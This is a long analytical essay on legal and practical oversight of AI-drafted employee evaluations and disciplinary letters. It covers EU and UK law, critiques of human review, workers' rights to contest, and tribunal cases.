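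Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or supply a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the employer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. These duties resemble the regulators' conditions for review, but they concern how oversight is set up more than what a manager did with a particular draft.

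A supplier can avoid most of these duties if its system qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3). Two of the four grounds could appeal to the maker of a drafting tool. One covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, and the other covers systems that perform a preparatory task for an assessment. A tool that only prepares a draft for the manager seems to fit the second.

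The European Commission reads the exemption for preparatory tasks much more narrowly. On its reading, a preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little influence on it, like indexing or searching files. If the system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, its role is decisive and the exemption does not apply. The Commission's example of a tool that qualifies gathers monthly attendance records into reports for managers. It does not score or flag anyone, and the managers evaluate their staff independently. The draft about the support engineer evaluates the engineer and recommends against promotion, so it is well outside that example.

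An Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, whichever ground for exemption its supplier relies on. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) concludes that this rule removes a substantial proportion of HR uses from the exemption.

The three kinds of drafting come out differently:

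- **Polishing** can qualify. The Commission describes a consultancy where managers decide on promotions, write their justifications and assign ratings before a writing assistant improves the language and flags possibly biased wording. The assistant creates no new content, and the managers check the text again. This counts as improving a completed human activity.
- **Drafting from company data** almost certainly does not qualify. The tool selects evidence about a named worker and turns it into an assessment of that worker's performance. The Commission's draft specifically includes appraisals that AI systems generate and that feed directly into employee files.
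- **Drafting from notes** is harder. A supplier could argue that the manager did the evaluating and the model merely wrote it up. That is plausible if the notes say "not ready for promotion, missed the March deadline" and the draft says the same in full sentences. It is much less plausible if the notes list events and the model supplies "lacks ownership". Since the same tool can do either, depending on what a manager types, a supplier would struggle to show that it never evaluates anyone.

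A supplier can't easily avoid this by splitting the product either, because the Commission would assess a search module and a writing module together if their joint output influences a decision about a person. It leaves room for a tool that checks a finished human evaluation for errors and contradictions, or links the evaluation's conclusions to the records.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that an organisation can itself take on the duties of a provider if it uses a general-purpose tool, like a chatbot, for a high-risk purpose such as performance management. Those duties include risk management and technical documentation, which few HR departments have experience with. It is much less clear whether one manager's private use of ChatGPT would trigger these duties for the employer.

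The Commission published its guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a drafting tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid these duties for years, but data protection law applies in the meantime.

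### What employers call decision support

The ICO has some evidence that employers can overestimate their own review. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it talked to more than 30 employers about automated tools in recruitment. Many described their tools as decision support and said that people made the actual choices. The ICO found that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools themselves were producing decisions with serious effects on candidates, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

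The employers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample. The finding also concerns recruitment rather than performance review, and a recruiter may face hundreds of applications from strangers. The support engineer's manager oversees twelve people and has worked with them all year, so is far better placed to notice that a draft is wrong. The finding still weakens any argument that relies on the employer's own description, because many of these firms seem to have misjudged their own practices, even though they were willing to discuss them with a regulator.

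Official figures may understate how many businesses use automated decision-making. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using it in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. The assessment attributes the low figure partly to firms classifying their systems as "decision support", and infers that many of those systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings, which the ICO published on the same day as its draft guidance, suggest that the label is weak evidence of human involvement.

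The same assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its output, and 67% reported significant checking. Only 2% reported no oversight. The figures cover all kinds of AI, and "checking" could mean anything from reading the full evidence record to skimming for typing errors. Many of the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they checked.

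## The view that human review cannot be relied on

The regulators' conditions are based on the assumption that a reviewer with enough authority, training and information will catch the machine's mistakes. Some critics think the assumption is false, and that requiring human review can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes the fullest case in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Most of the examples come from courts, police forces and welfare offices, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government.

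### Green's argument

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, WP251 among them, ask for "meaningful" human input. Green thinks all three approaches fail, for reasons that can be set out in steps:

1. Policymakers permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees its output.
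2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell good output from bad and can add what the algorithm leaves out.
3. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably, even when they have the power to overrule the algorithm, an explanation of its output and training.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it reassures officials and the public that the algorithm is safe to use.
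5. It also lets the agency's leaders and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green concludes that human oversight should not be what makes an algorithm acceptable.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which rests on experiments and court data about predictions, such as scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Green explains that review is difficult because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check them. This applies only partly to a drafted evaluation, because the support engineer's manager can look up whether the client moved a deadline, while a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The recommendation against promotion is much closer to Green's cases, because it depends on a prediction of how the engineer would perform in a job the engineer has never held.

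But Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and that people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green leaves open how much oversight could improve. None of this research involved managers reading a language model's prose about a colleague.

Another part of the argument is that institutions make conflicting claims about their tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, because it can only improve decisions by changing some of them. Austria's public employment service praised its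 algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

If an employer claims that drafts make evaluations fairer or more objective, it is claiming that they change what managers conclude. It can't then answer every complaint by saying that the judgement was the manager's own. An employer can avoid this contradiction by claiming only that drafts save typing.

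### What Green would ask of an employer

Green would make the institution justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. This differs from banning algorithms in general or removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. An agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgement, people would make it alone unless the algorithm is trustworthy and rigorous research shows that it helps them.

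The agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee the tool. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with the practitioners who would use the tool, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

Evaluating a worker takes a lot of judgement, since no rule defines qualities such as "ownership". Under Green's test, managers would therefore write evaluations themselves unless the employer could show that drafts improve them. The employer could test this by giving some managers drafts containing known errors, giving others only the records, and comparing the results. BCG's figures on hours saved and on managers' opinions of their own reviews would not be enough.

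Green also argues that if an algorithm ignores something a decision has to take into account, the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it, because staff tend to focus on whatever the algorithm emphasises. The support engineer's draft evaluation ignores the medical leave, and the employer has good reason to keep that information from the tool. Green's position therefore probably implies that managers should write such evaluations from scratch.

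A private company has no voters, so the approval stage has no obvious equivalent there. A union or works council comes closest. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction and the design of these systems. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it.

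### Who takes the blame for a faulty warning

The fifth step of Green's argument draws on *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but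 other people had designed the control room, and the plant's management had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

The lateness warning could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the HR manager checks the six late arrivals and signs the letter, and the employee then proves that the "previous conversations about punctuality" never happened. The company reprimands the HR manager for not checking. That may be fair, but someone else bought a tool that writes such sentences, connected it to the clock but not to any record of conversations, and decided how many letters one person should handle in a day. Unless the company also changes the tool, the next letter can contain the same kind of mistake.

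Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The contrast suggests that the power to edit a draft makes a manager easier to blame. An employer that adds an editing window and a sentence about responsibility has nominally given the manager a way to prevent errors, whether or not the manager has time to use it.

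The comparison is limited because Elish studied public blame after well-publicised accidents, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. A dismissed worker would normally sue the employer, so a company can shift public blame to a manager more easily than it can shift the damages. Some managers also deserve the blame, such as those who have the records open and plenty of time but still sign without reading.

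### What labour bodies and legislators want

The main European proposals stop well short of banning machine-drafted evaluations, and most still rely on human review, although Green's argument might seem to lead to a ban.

The Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents the country's employees, wants to keep Article 22's prohibition on fully automated decisions. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the chamber's position paper, rejects the change because it would open the "floodgates" to automated decisions. The paper also opposes turning the duty to train staff in AI into a recommendation, since poorly trained staff would find oversight harder. The chamber is therefore defending human oversight, and the prohibition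 it wants to keep would not apply to an employer that can show real review by a manager.

In its reply to a European Commission consultation, the European Trade Union Confederation calls for new, binding EU legislation on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers (ETUC, 2026).

The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (December 2025) goes partway toward this view. It recommends that decisions on dismissals, contract renewals, pay changes and disciplinary action "should always be taken by a human being". Performance evaluations are not on that list, though the resolution calls for meaningful human oversight of every decision that algorithmic management systems support. It also states that employers' use of the technology should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained".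 Green would regard this reliance on oversight as the same mistake.

The resolution's prohibitions would bar employers from processing data on workers' emotional states, private communications (with narrow exceptions), off-duty activity and sensitive matters such as health. A tool that drafts evaluations from company data would lose access to direct messages, a change many workers would welcome. It would also have to work without medical records, so only the manager could take the support engineer's leave into account.

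The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, but accounts differ on what it asked for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed a call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. The adopted text still asks the Commission to submit "a proposal", provided that it first assesses the impact, including on competitiveness and small firms. The text does not specify the proposal's legal form.

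The Commission has moved slowly since. It replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* described the reply as vague. In July it opened a second consultation on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management as one of five priority areas, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The ETUC replied, in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, that the proposals were not ambitious enough and that non-legislative measures would not work. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) considered it uncertain whether all five areas would get new measures. The consultation ran until 28 September. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose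 one directive or several. At the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, still hoped to see the act adopted in early December.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban intrusive surveillance, require employers to suspend harmful systems and keep employers responsible for software they buy. The last two demands address the problem Elish describes, because they put duties on the organisation that chose the tool.

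California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. Under the bill, if an employer relied mainly on an automated system, a human reviewer would have had to examine the system's output along with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations and personnel files. This treated a manager's evaluation as a check on the automated system, but if a language model wrote the evaluation, the reviewer could be comparing one system's output with another's.

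### The case for keeping the tools, and the human

Opponents of a ban can reply that, if Green is right that people judge algorithms badly and bring their own biases to the task, the same people will not become fair when the employer takes the draft away. The studies of managers' ratings support this reply. It is a weaker objection to Green's position than to a simple ban, because Green's test is whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Green also points out that rejecting an algorithm need not mean leaving things as they are. An employer worried about biased managers can train them, define its standards or ask a second person who knows the worker.

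A ban could also push managers towards tools that nobody supervises. Many managers in the Predictive Index survey already put workers' details into public chatbots, and an employer that declines to buy a drafting system has little way of seeing what its managers paste into chatbots at home. This is a serious objection, but the survey doesn't show that bans cause the behaviour. Testing that would require comparing employers that forbid drafting with similar employers that provide an approved tool.

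Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses three links between human oversight and fairness. Oversight may reduce errors and bias, which is the claim Green disputes. It also gives the affected person someone to hold accountable, since an AI system cannot compensate a victim and is not deterred by the threat of a penalty. Finally, a person can respond with empathy, as in the paper's example of a teacher who talks to a student who keeps doing badly, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and arranges extra time.

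The support engineer might reasonably want the same from a manager, even if a model could write an equally accurate review. A worker who is about to lose a promotion may want the person responsible to have listened and to be able to explain the decision. A manager meets that need by talking to the engineer and thinking about the case, and signing a finished draft involves neither. The empathy argument is therefore a much stronger reason to have a manager make the decision than to have one check a model's draft.

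Corrêa and colleagues see an advantage in oversight because it helps allocate liability to a particular person, but Elish warns that this person may have had little control. Both can be right if people are held responsible for what they control. The manager would answer for ignoring available records, and the executive who approved the tool would answer for its gaps and for the workload. Corrêa and colleagues themselves criticise the EU's AI Act for lacking provisions on oversight by organisations.

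### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Whether managers notice errors in drafts and whether managers with drafts write better evaluations than managers without them are factual questions. Green's claim that oversight rules encourage institutions to adopt poor systems is also factual, but the evidence for it is weaker. Green gives examples such as the *Loomis* ruling but doesn't compare institutions that have such rules with institutions that don't. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often it happens to managers.

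Experiments can't show who should be accountable for the errors that remain after human review. If a company proved that its managers corrected 95 of every 100 false statements, it would still have to decide who owes an explanation to the workers affected by the other five. A detection rate also can't determine whether a worker is entitled to a human judgement even if it is no more accurate than the machine's.

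Who has to prove whether oversight works is also a choice. Green would require the institution to show that it works before using the tool, whereas employers that rely on the manager's signature in effect wait for someone to show that it has failed. While there is so little direct evidence about drafted evaluations, that choice largely determines whether an employer may use them at all.

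## The view that the worker's right to challenge matters most

The support engineer could probably find the errors in the draft within a minute. The engineer knows that the client moved two of the deadlines, may still have the emails, and remembers being ill without checking the leave system. Some legal scholars therefore care more about what happens when the worker disagrees than about what happens before the manager signs. On this view, a review is meaningful if the worker can dispute the evaluation and get an answer from someone who investigates and can change the result.

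Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, modelled on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing when a decision goes against them. They want this right in addition to rules that govern AI systems as a whole. They sort rights to contest along two axes. One runs from precise rules, such as a deadline for replying, to broad standards, such as reasonableness, and the other runs from procedure to substance. The second axis matters a great deal to workers because an employer can honour a purely procedural right by holding a hearing and rejecting every complaint.

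An explanation alone gives the worker little to argue with. If the manager tells the engineer "you missed three deadlines", the engineer has a reason but cannot disprove it without knowing which three. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons but no evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, reaches a forum with no clear criteria, or wins and nothing changes.

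Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms. People who had obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those who had obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this does not show evidence causes success, because cases that reach court are unusual. The coding is also a problem, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people were likely to do better anyway.

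### What EU law lets a worker find out

The main EU ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit company told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it supplied even suggested she was creditworthy. It claimed trade secrecy protected the rest.

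The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to contest the result. The Court suggested that the company might meet its duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that cites trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

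Explaining the procedure actually applied works better for a credit score than for a paragraph of prose. A manager could ask the model why it wrote "lacks ownership", but the reply would be new text, not a record of that procedure. The employer would learn more by running the tool again with the deadlines corrected and checking whether it still recommends against promotion. The employer would have to repeat this several times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently.

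The right to this explanation covers only solely automated decisions. But the Court distinguished it from the ordinary right to see one's own data and check that they are correct, which has no such limit. The engineer can therefore ask for the project tracker entries even if a person made the decision, and probably for the unedited draft too, if the employer kept it. Colleagues' comments are harder to get because they are also the colleagues' data, though the employer cannot use that as a reason to refuse everything.

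Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect, because it applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a manager reviewed that output carefully. A worker whom the decision significantly affects, and who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle the worker to another review or a correction. Workers may also struggle to use it before December 2027, when the high-risk duties for employment tools begin, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

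The Platform Work Directive provides more of what a worker needs to challenge a decision, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, even if an automated system only supported it. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

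Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence of how it works in practice. The directive does not cover the support engineer, but an ordinary employer could adopt the same deadlines.

### The UK safeguards and older dismissal law

Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been able to take solely automated decisions on wider legal grounds. In return, according to Leiu's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, they must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. These four safeguards, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, too apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

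An employer that says the manager decided a drafted evaluation owes the engineer none of the four safeguards. But to show that the manager merely signed the draft, the engineer needs information that those safeguards might have provided. The Uber drivers had to sue to overcome a similar claim. An employer could avoid this problem by offering the safeguards for every drafted evaluation, however good it believes its managers' reviews to be.

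Dismissal law avoids the problem because it applies however the employer reached its decision. In misconduct cases, tribunals use a test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978). The employer must have genuinely believed that the worker was guilty, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and carried out a reasonable investigation by the time it formed that belief. Tribunals ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the worker, not whether they would have done so themselves.

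Under a code of practice from Acas, the public body that deals with workplace disputes, the worker should receive enough information to prepare an answer. Different people should investigate and hold the hearing where practicable, and wherever possible a manager with no earlier role in the case should hear the appeal. Similar steps matter when the complaint is poor performance. The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered such a case in *Stobart v Zen Internet*. A tribunal had found a chief executive's dismissal unfair because the company had not followed its own procedure for establishing the facts, hearing his side and offering an appeal.

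### Whether a drafted disciplinary note can rest on a reasonable investigation

It can, if somebody has investigated before the model writes. A model with only the clock data can describe the lateness but cannot ask the employee about it, and a recent case shows how much asking can matter.

In *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (2026), an employment tribunal in Leicester considered the dismissal of a service engineer whose timesheets totalled a little over ten hours more than the vehicle tracker and CCTV records. The engineer explained that he followed an approved practice of working through his breaks and adding the time at the end of the day. The director dismissed him for falsifying timesheets without first asking his line manager, who had signed them and later confirmed the practice. The tribunal accepted that the director honestly believed he had committed fraud, but found that she lacked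 reasonable grounds and had not investigated properly.

No AI was involved, and the ruling does not bind other tribunals. Still, a model connected to the trackers and timesheets could easily have produced the same accusation, and a manager could have confirmed every figure without discovering that the accusation was wrong, because the missing evidence was the worker's explanation. The HR manager's letter about six late arrivals also lacks the employee's explanation. If the manager signs it without asking the employee about them, a later dismissal that relies on that warning has a weak basis.

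A reviewer can also fail before the worker has any chance to reply. In *Mr C Ward v Authenticated By Limited*, which a London tribunal heard in October 2025, HR emailed a director a draft dismissal letter with instructions to sign it and wording for the covering email. The director sent it that day. An outside consultant had recommended only a final written warning, and nobody had put the letter's new allegations to the worker. The company accused him in the letter of continuing to contact colleagues during his suspension, but it could prove only one exchange, in which he told a colleague to tell the truth.

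The tribunal found that the director had neither reviewed the evidence nor reached his own decision. The dismissal was also unfair for several other reasons, so the case does not establish that signing someone else's letter always makes a dismissal unfair. Although a person wrote the letter, it presented one message as a pattern of misconduct, much as the drafted lateness warning presents six clock entries as "persistent disregard".

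The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. HR had written a script for the manager who ran a disciplinary hearing. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair if the decision maker relies...* (2025), the script described one of the worker's answers as "evasive", and the word reappeared in the dismissal letter. The appeal judge saw some merit in the complaint that such wording could influence the outcome. The dismissal stood because the manager had answered questions about it under cross-examination, and the tribunal accepted that he had made up his own mind.

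A manager who signs "lacks ownership" could pass the same test by explaining, in their own words, what the engineer did to deserve the phrase. In *Alom*, the worker had not seen the transcripts of two interviews with his accuser, but this did not matter because the decision-maker had not seen them either. That reasoning is harder to apply to drafting tools, because a manager who never opens the records still takes in a version of them through the tool's summary. It would be unfair to withhold those records from the worker on the ground that no human relied on them.

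In *Generative AI and dismissal*, Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) advise managers to reach their own decision on the evidence before asking a model for the outcome letter. They expect tribunals to treat prompts and outputs as documents that an employer may have to disclose. A worker's lawyer could then compare the prompt with the evidence to see whether the reasons came from the manager or the model.

### Two Australian rulings on letters written with ChatGPT

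The UK cases above concern text that people wrote. Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has considered at least two letters that bosses wrote with ChatGPT.

*Dismissed by ChatGPT* (Clifford, 2025) describes *Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong*, in which a business owner used ChatGPT to write an email to a housekeeping supervisor. In the email, he said the company had decided to remove her position and offered a conversation about other roles before "any final steps". The law required the company to consult her before making a final decision. The owner argued that English was not his first language and that the email did not necessarily convey what he meant. The commissioner did not accept this as an excuse for failing to speak to her face to face. He found the dismissal unfair because the company had not consulted her, not because the owner had used ChatGPT.

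In the other case, the law firm Cornerstone Legal dismissed a legal assistant, Daniel O'Hurley, on 7 March 2024 for abandoning his job, according to CCIWA's *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal case*. HR Leader reports that O'Hurley had provided medical certificates for absences and that the firm had offered him a promotion. The firm maintained that his employment ended only on 20 March, after five days of unexplained absence. The commissioner found that one of the firm's directors, "being frustrated with the applicant", had used ChatGPT to draft a letter to him, and that it was a termination letter.

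Both bosses seem to have decided what they wanted before they opened ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the rulings about a manager who accepts a conclusion that the tool reached first. But *Lord* suggests that an employer will find it hard to disown a sentence by blaming the model, and that a conversation would have exposed the misunderstanding before it led to a dismissal.

### Why an employer might keep quiet about the draft

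A worker who does not know that a model wrote the evaluation will not think to ask what records the model searched. Employers have a reason not to tell workers, because people dislike feedback from AI.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees the same imaginary feedback, which praised them for meeting deadlines and advised them to communicate better. They gave each participant one of four accounts of how the supervisor had produced it. The table shows the average reactions on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

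| Reaction | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor reviewed and approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of taking questions to the supervisor | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on the relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
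| Effect on work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |

Participants reacted worse to fully AI-written feedback than to the supervisor's own on eight of the nine reactions measured. The difference between the supervisor's own feedback and an approved AI draft was not statistically significant in the main analysis. This result is weak evidence that workers don't mind approved drafts, because each of those groups had fewer than 45 people and the averages for approved drafts were lower. Only 64% of participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and among those who did, the differences between the four versions were generally larger.

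The participants imagined mild feedback, not losing a promotion, so the effect at work could be larger or smaller. The incentive is still a problem for anyone who relies on disclosure, because an employer gains most by keeping quiet and, if it has to disclose, gains by adding that the manager reviewed and approved the text. Marót and colleagues varied only what they told people, so the benefit came from the claim of review, and an employer could get it without any real checking. The second row also matters because a worker who is reluctant to take questions to the supervisor is less likely to raise an error informally.

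An employer's silence can also backfire. In *Alom*, the worker learned of HR's script only after applying for it during the case, and Irwin Mitchell was not surprised that he saw it as a "smoking gun".

### Errors that workers will not report

Even with full disclosure, workers will report only some of the errors they see. Hardly anyone will appeal a draft that wrongly credits them with a colleague's project, for example. An employer that judges its tool by the number of complaints will therefore miss most errors in workers' favor.

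A worker also has no false sentence to dispute when the draft leaves out good work. Suppose the engineer spent weeks helping a new colleague in conversations that left no record, and the draft contains only a bland "met expectations". The engineer can mention the work if someone asks, but may never learn that another colleague, who gave help through the messaging system, received a glowing paragraph for it. A manager who has watched both of them all year is better placed to notice the difference.

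Fear of retaliation can also keep workers from challenging a review. The worker in *Ward* had disputed his contract and brought a partly successful claim for a bonus, and the tribunal thought it likely that the company wanted to dismiss him because he had become "a thorn in the side". He did not appeal, and the executive who would have heard the appeal told the tribunal that he would have rejected it. In *Lambert*, the tribunal accepted the line manager's evidence that the directors told her, on the day she explained the practice to them, that she might lose her job too. Two cases cannot show how common retaliation is, but a worker may stay quiet about a disappointing review even if they think retaliation is uncommon.

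Workers who do take legal action face a slow process. New single claims to UK employment tribunals rose by 39% in 2025/26 and the open caseload by 55%, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). From January 2027, workers will qualify for unfair dismissal protection after six months instead of two years, and the cap on compensation will end. These changes give employers more reason to take internal appeals seriously, but they will probably add to the tribunal backlog.

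Language models have made complaining easier. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports a survey of 501 UK employers by the insurance and consulting firm Gallagher. Among those with more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% said staff using AI to write complaints had contributed. A nervous worker may well find it easier to send a well-organised letter, but a manager who receives ten pages may be tempted to have a model summarise them and write the reply. A worker who challenged a model-drafted evaluation would then get a model-drafted answer.

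A union or works council could complain without exposing any individual worker. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for a group right to contest AI systems, in several forms. A group could also see patterns that one worker cannot, such as drafts that describe everyone who took long leave as less productive. But it would not know the details of one person's work, such as the fact that the client moved the engineer's deadlines.

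### The support engineer's appeal

Suppose the manager signs the draft unchanged and the engineer receives it a week before the promotion committee meets. The engineer then has time to challenge it before the committee decides. If the engineer saw it only after the committee had rejected the promotion, an appeal would have to reverse that decision, and someone else might already have the job.

The engineer asks which deadlines the review refers to and what "lacks ownership" means. The employer supplies the tracker entries and confirms that a tool wrote the first version from them. The engineer finds the client's emails and sends them in, which quickly corrects the false fact. No reviewer could have corrected it with less effort.

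"Lacks ownership" takes longer to challenge, since the engineer can only ask for an example. If the manager's only examples are the three deadlines, the manager should remove the phrase. If the manager describes two occasions when the engineer left a fault for others to fix, the engineer can respond to those, and the review now contains a judgement the manager can defend. Either way, the challenge has made the manager do the thinking they should have done before signing.

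The engineer can also decide whether to mention the medical leave, and could tell the person who hears the appeal but ask that the committee learn only that the year was shorter than usual. Some workers would rather lose the argument than discuss an illness with a senior manager, and for them an appeal cannot correct this omission.

Someone other than the line manager should hear the appeal and have the records and the engineer's evidence. That person should check whether the recommendation still stands when the evaluation counts one late delivery over a shorter year, and should have the power to send a corrected case to the committee. UK dismissal law does not require any of this, since nobody has dismissed the engineer. The engineer would have to use the company's grievance procedure, or bring a discrimination claim if the illness amounts to a disability.

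If the appeal succeeds, the employer must also remove the old version from the systems the tool searches, or the three missed deadlines could turn up again in next year's draft.

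## When the law treats a drafted evaluation as the machine's decision

Workers have stronger rights under data protection law if a machine made a decision about them than if their manager did. In the EU, the employer may also have broken the law by leaving the decision to the machine. So when a worker disputes a drafted evaluation, the worker and the employer both have reason to argue about whether the manager or the machine made the decision.

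European law addressed the automated evaluation of workers long before language models existed. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of them. Its first example of such an aspect was "performance at work". In *Minding the machine* (2000), Bygrave traces the idea to a French law of 1978.

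The European Commission gave two main reasons for the article while drafting it. In 1990 it wanted people to have a part in important decisions about themselves, which they lose if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". In 1992 it added a concern about what amounts to automation bias. It warned that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to computer output, which seems objective and beyond dispute, and give up responsibility for the result.

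The second reason is hard to reconcile with the word "solely". If a manager defers to a machine, a human was involved, and the article would seem not to apply in the situation that worried the Commission. Bygrave resolved this by looking at what the person did. A decision can formally belong to a manager and still be solely automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. Dutch appeal judges took much the same approach to Uber 23 years later.

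Bygrave compared the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions to a house of cards, because it applied only if several conditions were all met. In the UK, a worker who wanted to rule out such decisions in advance had to send the employer a written notice.

### The three elements of Article 22

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The phrase "performance at work" moved to the definition of profiling in Article 4. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a worker no longer has to object before it applies.

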